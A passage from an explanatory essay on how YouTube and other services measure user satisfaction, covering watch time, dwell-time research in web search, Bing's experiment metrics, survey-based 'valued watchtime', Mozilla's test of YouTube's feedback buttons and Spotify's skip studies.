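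The remark about scrolling is consistent with his old argument against clicks, since scrolling and clicking can both mean that people haven't found what they want. The claim that YouTube isn't designed to maximize time is harder to reconcile with his own account of 2012 to 2016. Both could be true if he meant that watch time was always a proxy for value, or if he was describing the current system, which also uses satisfaction surveys.

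The litigation also made internal documents public. *YouTube* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, collects excerpts that the group considers damaging. One dates from June 2012, three months after the switch to watch time: "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." It comes from an employee's review notes on an app for creators, so it is weak evidence of the recommender's purpose.

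A 2018 strategy document estimates that about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. They would have accounted for at least 64 million hours a day, more than 6% of the billion-hour target. Heavy use does not prove dissatisfaction, but measuring total hours gives the most weight to the heaviest users, whose satisfaction is most in question. In a 2019 planning document, YouTube teams wrote that getting people to use the site more often each day was "not well aligned" with their work on digital wellbeing.

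These documents date from after the target was met, and they concern wellbeing rather than viewers' satisfaction with what they had watched. The jury found YouTube negligent, according to a press release from the Tech Oversight Project. The verdict concerned the company's conduct and didn't settle whether watch time had tracked satisfaction.

### The missing survey

If YouTube surveyed viewers before and after March 2012, it doesn't appear to have published the results. Its August 2012 post and Goodrow's 2015 interview report only behavior. In *You know what's cool?*, the 2017 post that announced the billion hours, Goodrow again calls watch time a better way than views to tell whether someone "really enjoyed" a video and gives no survey figure.

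YouTube had surveys by the end of this period. Covington and colleagues mention them, along with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they trained the network that picks candidate videos on completed views. There were vastly more completed views, which helped the network learn about obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated.

The argument that watch time was better than clicks is therefore based on reasoning and on what users did, but it is still a good one. Few people want to open a string of mislabeled videos, and leaving within seconds is a fairly clear sign that a video wasn't what someone expected. Watch time is much less informative about the videos people keep watching. Wojcicki asks in *Stretch* which of two videos makes someone happier if they watch each for ten minutes, and a ranker trained only on watch time would treat the two viewings as equal.

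Goodrow came to a similar view. In *Cristos Goodrow*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says YouTube moved to watch time on the premise that time spent is related to value, though perhaps "not perfectly". He recalls flicking through television channels late one night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. If asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. According to Goodrow and Wojcicki, YouTube began to include user satisfaction in its recommendations in 2015, while it was still working toward its billion-hour goal.

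## Academic studies of reading time, search behaviour and reported satisfaction, 2010 to 2025

YouTube published no survey results showing that viewers were more satisfied after it replaced clicks with watch time. Web search researchers had been comparing people's behavior with judgments of their satisfaction since at least 2005. The comparison is easier for search than for entertainment because a searcher usually wants something in particular and can tell whether a page provides it.

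### The 30-second rule

Search engines log which results people click, but people tend to click whatever is near the top or has an appealing caption. Dwell time helps separate useful clicks from mistakes, since someone who opens the wrong page often leaves quickly. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) used a browser plugin to ask searchers how satisfied they were. Their answers correlated strongly with search activity, and dwell time was one of the features used to predict them. The study also gave the field a simple rule that counts a click as satisfied if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds.

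*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples that the rule misclassifies. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page that didn't satisfy them. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and was satisfied after 19 seconds.

Kim and colleagues sampled 7,500 queries and their clicks from ten days of a large search engine's logs to see how often dwell time is misleading. Assessors looked at each query, the queries before and after it, and the page the searcher opened, then rated how satisfied the searcher probably was on a five-point scale from "none" to "perfect". The top two ratings counted as satisfied, and 82.8% of clicks received one of them. The researchers then discarded satisfied clicks at random until there were equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied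 clicks, which left 3,204 in total.

Guessing would be right half the time on this set. A model using only dwell time was right 56.8% of the time. A model using the topic, the page's reading difficulty and some features of the query, but not dwell time, was right 73.7% of the time. Adding dwell time to that model raised its accuracy to 74.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

Dwell time became more useful when it was compared with normal times for similar pages. The best model using this comparison was right 80.9% of the time. Some of the gain came from knowing more about the page, because several of the new features describe normal reading times for similar pages and don't depend on how long the searcher stayed.

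### Why the threshold moves

Estimating normal dwell times takes far more clicks than assessors can rate, so Kim and colleagues labeled another 91,000 automatically. They counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then reworded the query, and as satisfied otherwise. For each type of page, they then looked for the dwell time above which satisfied clicks became more likely than dissatisfied ones. This threshold was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderately difficult ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. It was about 210 seconds for technical help pages and much lower for shopping pages. They used page length, among other features, to estimate normal times for new pages.

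Dissatisfied visits to moderately difficult pages most often lasted about 30 seconds, so the 30-second rule would count many of them as successes. On difficult pages, dissatisfied visits most often lasted over 50 seconds, probably because it takes longer to find out that a hard page doesn't have the answer.

These results don't mean that a search engine should replace 30 seconds with 160. The automatically labeled set also had equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas real searches mostly end well. Let f_S(t) be how common a dwell time t is among satisfied clicks, and f_D(t) how common it is among dissatisfied ones. Then

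odds that a click was satisfied = (f_S(t) / f_D(t)) × (share satisfied / share dissatisfied)

A balanced set has one satisfied click for every dissatisfied one. With the assessors' figure of 82.8% satisfied, the full logs have about 4.8. Suppose a stay of 20 seconds is twice as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones. A click with that stay is then probably dissatisfied in the balanced set, by 2 to 1, but probably satisfied in the full logs, by 4.8 to 2, or 2.4 to 1. The right threshold therefore depends on how good the search engine already is, as well as on the page.

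The logging method also affects the measured dwell times. Kim and colleagues measured dwell time from a click to the next click or query that the search engine recorded. If someone found the answer and then left the computer, the time away could count as reading. This would lengthen satisfied visits in particular, and may partly explain why the thresholds are so high. Several of the same researchers examined the issue in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), since a program on the user's device can record activity that a search engine's server can't.

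A bigger limitation is that the searchers didn't report whether they were satisfied. Assessors guessed, partly from whether the next query looked like another attempt, and the automatic labels relied only on whether the searcher had reworded the query. Hassan, Song and He (2011), in *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric*, had already criticized research that depended on judges who didn't know what the searcher wanted. In their large study, people reported whether they were satisfied with a whole search task, which might take several queries. Models trained on those answers and the sequence of actions during each task outperformed several other measures of search quality.

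People also differ in how they behave when satisfied. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* shows that models fitted to individual searchers, or to groups of similar ones, predict satisfaction better than one model for everybody. A slow reader may take a minute to reject a page that a fast reader is done with in 20 seconds.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

These findings concern whether the individual pages people stay on are the ones that satisfy them. Evidence from experiments is rare. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

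When a bug made Bing's search results worse, people who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads had become more relevant compared with the results around them. The bug therefore raised both queries and revenue. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term measures reflected the company's goals, Bing should deliberately make its results worse.

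In most A/B tests nobody knows whether the change was good for users, which is what the test is meant to find out. Here everyone could agree that it was bad, so the test showed which measures could be trusted to detect harm. To find a better measure, the researchers split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters can't judge a test by the number of users, because they decide how many people to put in each group. Queries per session can also mislead, because more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted to reduce queries per session, but only if people still completed their tasks.

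That leaves sessions per user, which they made a key part of how Bing judges experiments because they reasoned that satisfied users come back more often. As an invented example, suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. A fault raises queries per session by 12% and lowers sessions per user by 1%. The total rises by 11% to 22.2 queries (9.9 × 2.24). Someone watching only the total would miss that people were using the search engine less often.

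Sessions per user is still an indirect measure. A person who gives up and tries again an hour later has had two sessions, and Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to identify them. They didn't survey users to check that satisfied people return more often, and they give no figure for how the bug affected sessions. Small changes in habits are also hard to measure. For several of Bing's key metrics, running a test longer didn't narrow the uncertainty about the percentage effect, although more data normally would.

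*Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a later book on online experiments, explains that Bing still considers revenue but weighs it against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. It gives the example of a change that raised revenue dramatically without significantly worsening those measures. Revenue alone couldn't distinguish that change from the bug, which also raised revenue.

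In web search, thirty seconds on a page that someone has chosen is often a sign of satisfaction, while thirty more seconds of searching is usually a sign of dissatisfaction. The two are easy to tell apart in a search log because the page is separate from the search engine. On a video or social media feed, people look for content and enjoy it in the same place, so total time on the service includes both.

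### Liking a news story before and after reading it

News readers often have no particular question, which makes them more like the users of a recommender. For *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), Lu, Zhang and colleagues built a copy of a mobile news feed and asked 32 people to use it. Each person browsed four lists of 15 stories and could open as many as they liked, for as long as they liked. The stories came from a commercial Chinese news feed. Three experts had sorted them into high and low quality, marking down stories that were made up, vulgar, badly written or misleadingly headlined. The researchers balanced the lists so the two kinds of story appeared in the same positions and covered the same topics.

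When participants opened a story, they first answered the question, "How much do you expect to like or dislike reading this piece of news?" After reading, they rated how much they had liked it, again on a five-point scale. At the end of each list, they rated every story they had seen, whether or not they had opened it. Lu, Zhang and Ma had found in earlier work that people's liking for a story changes once they read it, and that the change depends on the story's quality. The new study examined how quality affects what people do as well as what they report.

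Participants opened 36% of the low-quality stories and 31% of the high-quality ones. In a week of logs from the real news feed, where the researchers hadn't balanced the positions, the same low-quality stories had a click rate of 15.4%, compared with 8.4% for the others. A separate group of assessors rated the low-quality headlines as more tempting. People were also more likely to open a story of either kind if the one before it was low-quality (35% compared with 29%), so a click partly depends on what else is on the screen.

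On the topics that interested participants most, reading lowered their rating of low-quality stories from 3.49 to 2.99 but barely changed their rating of high-quality stories, which went from 3.90 to 3.81. Across all the stories they opened, the correlation between the experts' assessment of quality and the participants' liking rose from 0.15 before reading to 0.33 after it. Liking after reading correlated much more strongly with participants' own opinion of the content's quality, at 0.82, but they gave both answers at the same moment, and a general good or bad impression could have influenced both.

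A ranker trained on clicks would have learned to favor the stories that people liked less. But participants spent longer on high-quality stories, by 0.42 standard deviations after the researchers converted reading times to logarithms to reduce the influence of very long visits. Participants also scrolled through a larger share of those stories, with a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. If these measures follow bell curves, then in a random pair with one story of each kind, the better story has the longer reading time about 62% of the time and the larger share scrolled through about 73% of the time. Both are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a single visit is weak evidence of a story's quality.

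The share of an article read probably tracks satisfaction better than reading time does because it accounts for the article's length. A reader can spend less time finishing a good short article than abandoning a bad long one. Kim and colleagues' results likewise suggest comparing reading time with what is normal for that kind of page.

Participants also spent longer on high-quality stories than on low-quality ones when they said they liked both, but the difference wasn't significant for stories they disliked. So reading time reflected more than how much people liked a story, and their survey answers didn't fully capture its quality.

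The experiment is small and somewhat artificial. A question before every story makes people stop and think, which few do when scrolling through the news. This may have made their clicks more careful than usual, which would be consistent with the larger gap in click rates on the real feed.

### When a shorter conversation is better

For users of some recommenders, time spent is a burden. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) studied nine systems that recommend films through a chat. They used 467 conversations with real people, who reported afterwards whether they were satisfied or frustrated. Most were frustrated. The best system satisfied 52% of its users, and the worst satisfied fewer than 2%.

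Researchers usually test such systems on old conversations, by checking whether the system suggests the film that someone mentioned at that point. Bernard and Balog compared the rankings that this and three other measures produced with the ranking by reported satisfaction. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of systems and counts how often the two rankings agree on which is better:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

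Tau measures how closely each metric's ranking of the nine systems matched the users' ranking. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on as many pairs of systems as they disagree on. The usual test had a tau of 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the share of recommendation rounds that ended in acceptance and 0.67 for the share of conversations in which the user accepted a recommendation. The best measure was the number of accepted recommendations per conversation turn, which had a tau of 0.78 and matched the users' order for 32 of the 36 pairs.

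With only nine systems, tau values between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the 0.32 could easily be due to chance, while the 0.67 and 0.78 probably aren't. The satisfaction reports and the new measures also came from the same conversations, so shared random error may have exaggerated the agreement.

The best measure counts each extra conversational turn against the system, whereas YouTube's watch-time ranker counted each extra second in a video's favor. Both can make sense, because a longer stay is a good sign only if the time is part of the benefit. Someone reading a good article is already getting what they came for, but someone who asks for a film wants to start watching it, and the conversation only delays that.

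Even the best measure missed some causes of frustration. One system came fourth by accepted recommendations per turn but seventh by satisfaction. Some users said it made relevant suggestions but was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstanding users. Bernard and Balog also tried replacing people with simulated users. The resulting rankings agreed only weakly with real users' satisfaction, with a tau of 0.37 for a simulator that ran on a large language model and 0.14 for an older kind.

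### Asking the same readers every week

In most of these studies, people answered questions about a single page, task or conversation, so the results can't show whether someone who is satisfied today will still be satisfied after months of recommendations. A group of American universities built a news service called POPROX partly to study such long-term effects. Since January 2025 it has emailed a personalized daily selection of Associated Press articles to subscribers who have agreed to take part in research.

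Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, explain why the service needs surveys as well as logs. Many subscribers read the headlines and never click on an article. They may be well informed and happy with the service, but in the logs they look much like people who have lost interest. Dwell time and the share of an article read can't separate the two groups, because both are measured only after a click.

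POPROX therefore sends readers a survey every week. For four weeks it asks about their perceptions, their experience and whether the newsletter meets their needs, and in the fifth it asks about the readers themselves. Some questions concern the whole week and others a particular newsletter. To keep the survey short, the researchers use a single question for each thing they want to measure.

Even so, Higley and colleagues report "very low engagement" with it, though they give no response rate. The participants had volunteered for a research project, so a commercial platform's users are unlikely to be keener. There is also a risk of nonresponse bias, since the people who answer may be the ones who like the newsletter most. The researchers are considering incentives, which could bring in more answers but might also change who gives them.

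## YouTube adds satisfaction surveys to watch time, 2015 to 2026

The POPROX researchers struggled to get even volunteers to answer a weekly survey. YouTube had more than a billion users, so it could collect plenty of survey answers even if most people ignored the questions. Arab News reported in late 2017 that Jim McFadden, an engineer on YouTube's recommendations, began thinking about satisfaction after watching videos such as a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he had liked it. He also worried that too many people saw their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials as a waste.

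### When surveys entered the system

Accounts differ on when YouTube acted on this concern. Wojcicki and Goodrow say that satisfaction became part of the recommendations in 2015. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman says the company changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Arab News describes a feature, introduced in January 2017, that used survey answers to predict and promote the videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. All of these dates could be right, since a company can collect survey answers before it trains on them, and can use them in one part of a recommender before another. At the end of 2017, Arab News still described watch time as YouTube's chief goal.

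By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users, though it did not say how many answered. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". This wording asks people to compare videos, so it may discourage them from rating almost everything highly. But someone whose whole feed improved might keep calling most videos average, so the answers could be a poor measure of whether the service had improved overall. YouTube also began giving less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people use them for different reasons.

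Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said that both metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators, but that YouTube had not yet decided how quality watch time would work. YouTube declined to comment on either metric.

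### How valued watchtime works

In his 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow described a measure called valued watchtime, which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate highly. It starts with a survey that asks a viewer to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. Anyone who gives one or two stars gets a follow-up question about why the rating was so low. Anyone who gives four or five also gets asked why, for instance whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. Time spent on a video counts as valued only if the viewer gave it four or five stars:

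valued watchtime = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ

Here tᵢ is the time spent on video i, and vᵢ is 1 if the viewer gave it four or five stars and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone watches 40 minutes of a talk show and gives it three stars, 12 minutes of a documentary and gives it five, and 8 minutes of a tutorial and gives it four. The watch time is 60 minutes and the valued watchtime is 20. Valued watchtime would rise to 60 minutes if the viewer gave the talk show a fourth star, but would stay at 20 if they gave the tutorial a fifth.

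Most viewings never get a rating, so YouTube trained a model on survey responses to predict how other viewers would have answered. It hasn't published how it turns the predictions into a total. A natural way would be to replace vᵢ with the predicted probability of four or five stars, so an unrated 10-minute viewing with a probability of 70% would add 7 minutes.

The system can also learn that the same action means different things when different people do it. Goodrow's example is someone who shares every video they watch, including the ones they rate one or two stars. The system gives little weight to shares when it picks videos for that person.

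YouTube checks the model by comparing its predictions with some survey answers kept out of the training data, because a model can match the answers it trained on by memorizing their quirks. Goodrow gives no figure for how accurate the predictions are. The held-back answers also come only from people who filled in the survey, so they can't show how well the model predicts for people who never do. Google researchers later tried to correct this problem.

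Valued watchtime still favors long videos. In the bow-tie example, people watched one minute of the short video and two minutes of the long one. If 90% of the short video's viewers rated it highly, it would average 0.9 minutes of valued watchtime per view. The long video would match that if only 45% of its viewers rated it highly. Survey ratings change which video ranks higher only when the difference in ratings is proportionally larger than the difference in watch time.

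A creator asked Goodrow whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube's VP Of Engineering Just Answered Creators' Recommendation Algorithm FAQs* (2021), he replied that it depended on which video the viewer was more likely to find satisfying. He said people tend to be more satisfied when they have watched more of a video, although some are satisfied after watching only a small part. Goodrow had access to a huge number of survey answers and was claiming that viewing and satisfaction tend to agree for individual videos, but he gave no correlation and didn't say how common the exceptions were.

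### A ranker with separate predictions

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) explains how YouTube combined engagement and satisfaction when it chose what to suggest after the current video. The ranker makes several predictions about each of a few hundred candidate videos. The paper groups these predictions into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. "Satisfaction" is a loose label, because a like is an action on the site and may not match what the same user would say in a survey.

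The system then combines the predictions into one score by what Zhao and colleagues call "weighted multiplication". They don't print the formula, but the usual form is

score = (prediction 1)^w₁ × (prediction 2)^w₂ × …

Suppose the ranker expects a viewer to watch video A for 10 minutes and rate it 3 stars, and to watch video B for 6 minutes and rate it 4.5. If both weights are 1, A scores 30 and B scores 27, so A ranks higher. If the rating has a weight of 2, it is squared, so A scores 90 and B scores 121.5, and B ranks higher. YouTube's engineers tuned the weights by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. Experiments can measure the effects of each choice of weights, but someone still has to decide how much watch time to give up for a higher rating.

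Predicting everything with one network saves computing power, but it can make the individual predictions worse. In the ordinary design, all the predictions share the same lower layers, and if two tasks have little in common, training for one can harm the other. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the shared layers with four or eight small networks called experts. Each task k has its own gate, which decides how much to use each expert:

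fₖ(x) = gₖ₁(x) · f₁(x) + gₖ₂(x) · f₂(x) + … + gₖₙ(x) · fₙ(x)

Here x describes the viewer, the video and the context, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the gate's values gₖᵢ(x) add up to 1. The task's own final layers turn the mixture fₖ(x) into a prediction. Training can adjust the gates so that tasks that need similar information share an expert and other tasks use different ones. Some engagement tasks shared several experts, while the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a few. This suggests that the information useful for predicting satisfaction differs from that useful for predicting engagement, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of objective conflict.

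The ranker also corrects for position. As in web search, people tend to click on whatever is near the top, and a model trained on those clicks would conclude that the videos there were better than they are. It would then rank them high again, which would bring them more clicks. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that sees only where a video appeared and related facts such as the type of device. During training, the system adds its output to the main network's:

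log-odds of a click = usefulness(viewer, video, context) + bias(position, device)

The side network can then account for the effect of position, so the main network can learn how much the viewer wanted the video. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats position as missing. In a live test, this correction raised engagement by 0.24%, while giving the main network the position as another input lowered it by 0.07%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the correction affected satisfaction.

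For their tests of the experts, they report both engagement, measured as time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction, based on ratings in user surveys. They compared three models with a baseline network that had no experts and was the same size as the four-expert model, where size is the number of multiplications needed for a prediction.

| Model | Size | Change in engagement | Change in survey satisfaction |
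|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no experts | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

These are among the few published results that give effects on both watching and survey answers from the same experiments, and both effects are positive for all three models. Part of the gain from eight experts came from the larger model size. Compared with an ordinary network of the same size, the experts added about 0.35 percentage points of engagement and 1.2 percentage points of satisfaction.

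Three results measured against the same baseline are little evidence of how closely the effects on engagement and satisfaction agree. The larger network without experts raised engagement half as much as the four-expert model did, but raised satisfaction about one and a half times as much. A team that looked only at watch time would therefore have chosen the model with the lower survey score. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so this difference may be due to chance.

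All three models predict people's reactions more accurately, and a ranker with better predictions can find videos that people will both watch for longer and rate more highly. Raising the weight on watch time, by contrast, moves videos above others that viewers would have rated more highly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cites this paper as evidence that YouTube trades satisfaction off against time spent on the site. The hand-tuned weights do involve such a trade-off, but the published experiments don't measure it, since they test better models rather than different weights.

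### Measuring satisfaction across the whole site

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube later replaced its scoring formula with a small neural network trained to maximize long-term satisfaction. YouTube used the network first for the suggestions beside a video, then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and a better model of how people go through a list added another 0.66%.

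The most useful experiment in the paper concerns what happens when someone ignores all the suggestions. They may go to the home page and find something good there, so a click on a suggestion is worth only what it adds to that alternative. The new ranker therefore scores each video by

(chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)) × (value after a click − value after leaving)

Suppose a viewer who leaves the suggestions can expect 5 units of satisfaction from the rest of YouTube. Video A has a 20% chance of a click and leads to 6 units, while video B has a 5% chance and leads to 10. The chance of leaving is 10% for both. A scores 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10) × (6 − 5), or about 0.7, and B scores 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) × (10 − 5), or about 1.7, so B ranks higher. If the 5 units from leaving were not subtracted, A would rank higher, with a score of 4.0 to B's 3.3.

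When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero in a live test, the satisfaction credited to the suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only its own part of the site would have mistaken the change for an improvement. Teams can make the same mistake with watch time, and switching to satisfaction doesn't prevent it.

By 2026 YouTube was using valued watchtime to judge live experiments on several parts of the site. In *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained YouTube's models to predict combinations of actions as well as single ones. In their example, a user has a 20% chance of clicking on a video, a 10% chance of saving it, and a 5% chance of doing both. If the two actions were unrelated, the chance of both would be only 2%. Predicting each action separately doesn't capture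 this connection.

Each test group typically had tens of millions of users. The change to the suggestions beside a video raised valued watchtime across YouTube by 0.08% and lowered the number of low-quality recommendations shown by 0.42%. A similar change to the home page raised valued watchtime by 0.05% and engagement with Shorts by 0.10%. In the notifications test, YouTube sent 7.2% fewer notifications, yet daily users rose by 0.17% and valued watchtime by 0.19%, and about 1% fewer people turned notifications off. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in daily users runs from 0.01% to 0.32%, so the rise could be almost nothing.

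Zhang and colleagues say that all their live experiments improved both engagement and satisfaction, and that the system didn't have to give up one to get the other. They chose which metrics to report in order to illustrate this. The metrics also overlap, because valued watchtime already includes engagement:

valued watchtime = watch time × share of that time that viewers value

Valued watchtime can rise even if viewers value a smaller share of the time they spend watching. If total watch time rose by 0.20% and valued watchtime by 0.08%, that share would have fallen by about 0.12%. Zhang and colleagues don't report total watch time, so their results can't rule out such a fall. Zhao and colleagues' older experiments are more informative because they measured watching and survey ratings separately.

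### Tabloid videos and satisfying falsehoods

The clearest example in YouTube's own account of engagement and satisfaction rising together is the demotion of tabloid videos. It began in 2015 and raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. At the billion hours a day that YouTube reached in 2016, that increase would be five million hours daily.

A ranker trained to maximize watch time had therefore been recommending videos that reduced it. The dip Wojcicki and Goodrow describe in the first weeks suggests that each tabloid video held attention better than its replacement. A ranker that learns from individual viewings would account for that advantage but not for the later loss of watch time.

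YouTube has published the tabloid change's effect on watch time, but no satisfaction survey scores from before and after it. Goodrow cites surveys and feedback showing that most viewers don't want recommendations of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking YouTube's rules, and that many find it upsetting. But borderline content includes conspiracy theories and false medical claims, and isn't the same as tabloid video. It is reasonable to think that satisfaction rose along with watch time, because viewers had less of something many of them disliked and chose to watch more, but this is an inference from their behavior.

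In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would also reduce recommendations of borderline content, which it said made up less than 1% of videos on the site. According to Goodrow, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. He doesn't say what happened to total watch time. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) found that after the change, people on other platforms shared fewer of the videos labeled as conspiracy content, but more of other conspiracy-oriented material.

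A ranker trained on surveys could still recommend borderline videos to some viewers unless a separate rule limits them. YouTube's surveys show that most viewers dislike these videos, but a very small share find them satisfying. Because the model predicts each person's answer, it can learn to keep a video away from the many people who would give it one star and recommend it to the few who would give it five.

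YouTube's Goodrow told Arab News in 2017 that he would love the satisfaction measure to push down videos denying the moon landing, but that people report being satisfied with all sorts of things. If a viewer called such a video one of the best of the week, YouTube would recommend it more widely. He made the same point in 2021 about people who enjoy videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore pays people to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model on their decisions, and gives the model's predictions priority over both engagement and predicted satisfaction.

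Viewers can also use ratings to support or punish a channel. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who choose to watch an extremist channel mostly agree with it. Many viewers also clicked dislike on YouTube's own video reviewing 2018 to protest its policies toward creators. YouTube can reduce this problem in surveys by choosing whom to ask, but it can't stop loyal fans from giving high ratings.

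### Mozilla tests the buttons

Critics couldn't see YouTube's survey answers, but they could test whether YouTube responded when people said they didn't want something. Mozilla tested this with a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. *Quantitative study* reports that the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's history. The fifth group had a placebo button that did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

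Mozilla analyzed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. About 6,100 of them rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as "bad" if it resembled a video the person had rejected. A team of 24 research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgments assessed the rest of the 163 million pairs. The assistants called 22% of their pairs bad, but this isn't an estimate of how often YouTube makes bad recommendations, because Mozilla chose most of those pairs to cover a wide range of likely similarity.

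The useful comparison is between a working button and the placebo:

share prevented = 1 − (bad recommendation rate with a working button / rate with the placebo)

According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with a placebo group, removing a video from the history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. One participant removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos with nearly identical titles about what happened to other people after they ate something.

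Mozilla also surveyed about 2,750 participants. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations. In the experiment, the controls had some effect, but it may be too small for people to notice.

YouTube replied that Mozilla's study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work" (Tubefilter, 2022). The company also said that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers (Washington Examiner, *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*). Tubefilter added that volunteers who install the study's extension may not be typical users, and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's.

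Random assignment answers part of this criticism, because unusual volunteers were equally likely to end up in any group and so can't explain the differences between buttons. The effects might still be larger or smaller for other people. YouTube's point about topics is harder to dismiss. Someone who rejects one video about a football match may only be tired of that match, but Mozilla would still count the next football video as a bad recommendation if it was similar enough. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that later viewing may justify more videos of the same kind. But it argues that the buttons should prevent unwanted recommendations because YouTube gives people no other way to do so.

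The study didn't ask people to rate the videos they went on to watch, so it can't show that they were less satisfied. It does show that explicitly rejecting a video often has little effect on later recommendations. Giving rejections little weight might even make sense in a model that predicts survey answers, if people who reject one video usually enjoy similar ones. Without YouTube's survey data, outsiders can't tell whether this is the case or whether the system gives past viewing too much weight.

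### What YouTube says now

YouTube tells creators on its current help page that its recommendation system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. In a 2025 interview covered in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Todd Beaupré, who leads YouTube's work on growth and discovery, said the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do, and that it uses likes, dislikes and survey answers to find out. The help page lists survey answers alongside what people watch, how long they watch it, and what they like, share or dismiss. YouTube doesn't publish the weight it gives to each, so creators can't tell how much a poor survey answer counts against a long viewing.

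## Spotify studies how a listener's purpose changes what engagement means, 2018 to 2020

YouTube's model can learn that a share means little when it comes from someone who shares everything. Researchers at the music service Spotify studied a related problem, in which one person's actions mean different things at different times. Someone who keeps skipping songs while cooking is probably not enjoying the playlist. The next day, the same person may also skip many songs while looking for new music, but be pleased to have found two worth keeping.

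A lack of skips is also hard to interpret. People who are driving or running can't easily touch their phones, so they may go an hour without skipping whether or not they like the music.

Research before Donier (2020) had found that each song has its own "skip profile", the rate at which people skip at each point in the song, and that this profile is stable over time and across regions. Donier's paper, *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, modeled the profile as a series of reactions to a few events within the song. The timing of these reactions was similar across genres, devices and listening contexts. These findings help explain when people skip, but Spotify had to ask listeners to learn whether a session with many skips was a good one.

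### Satisfaction with new music

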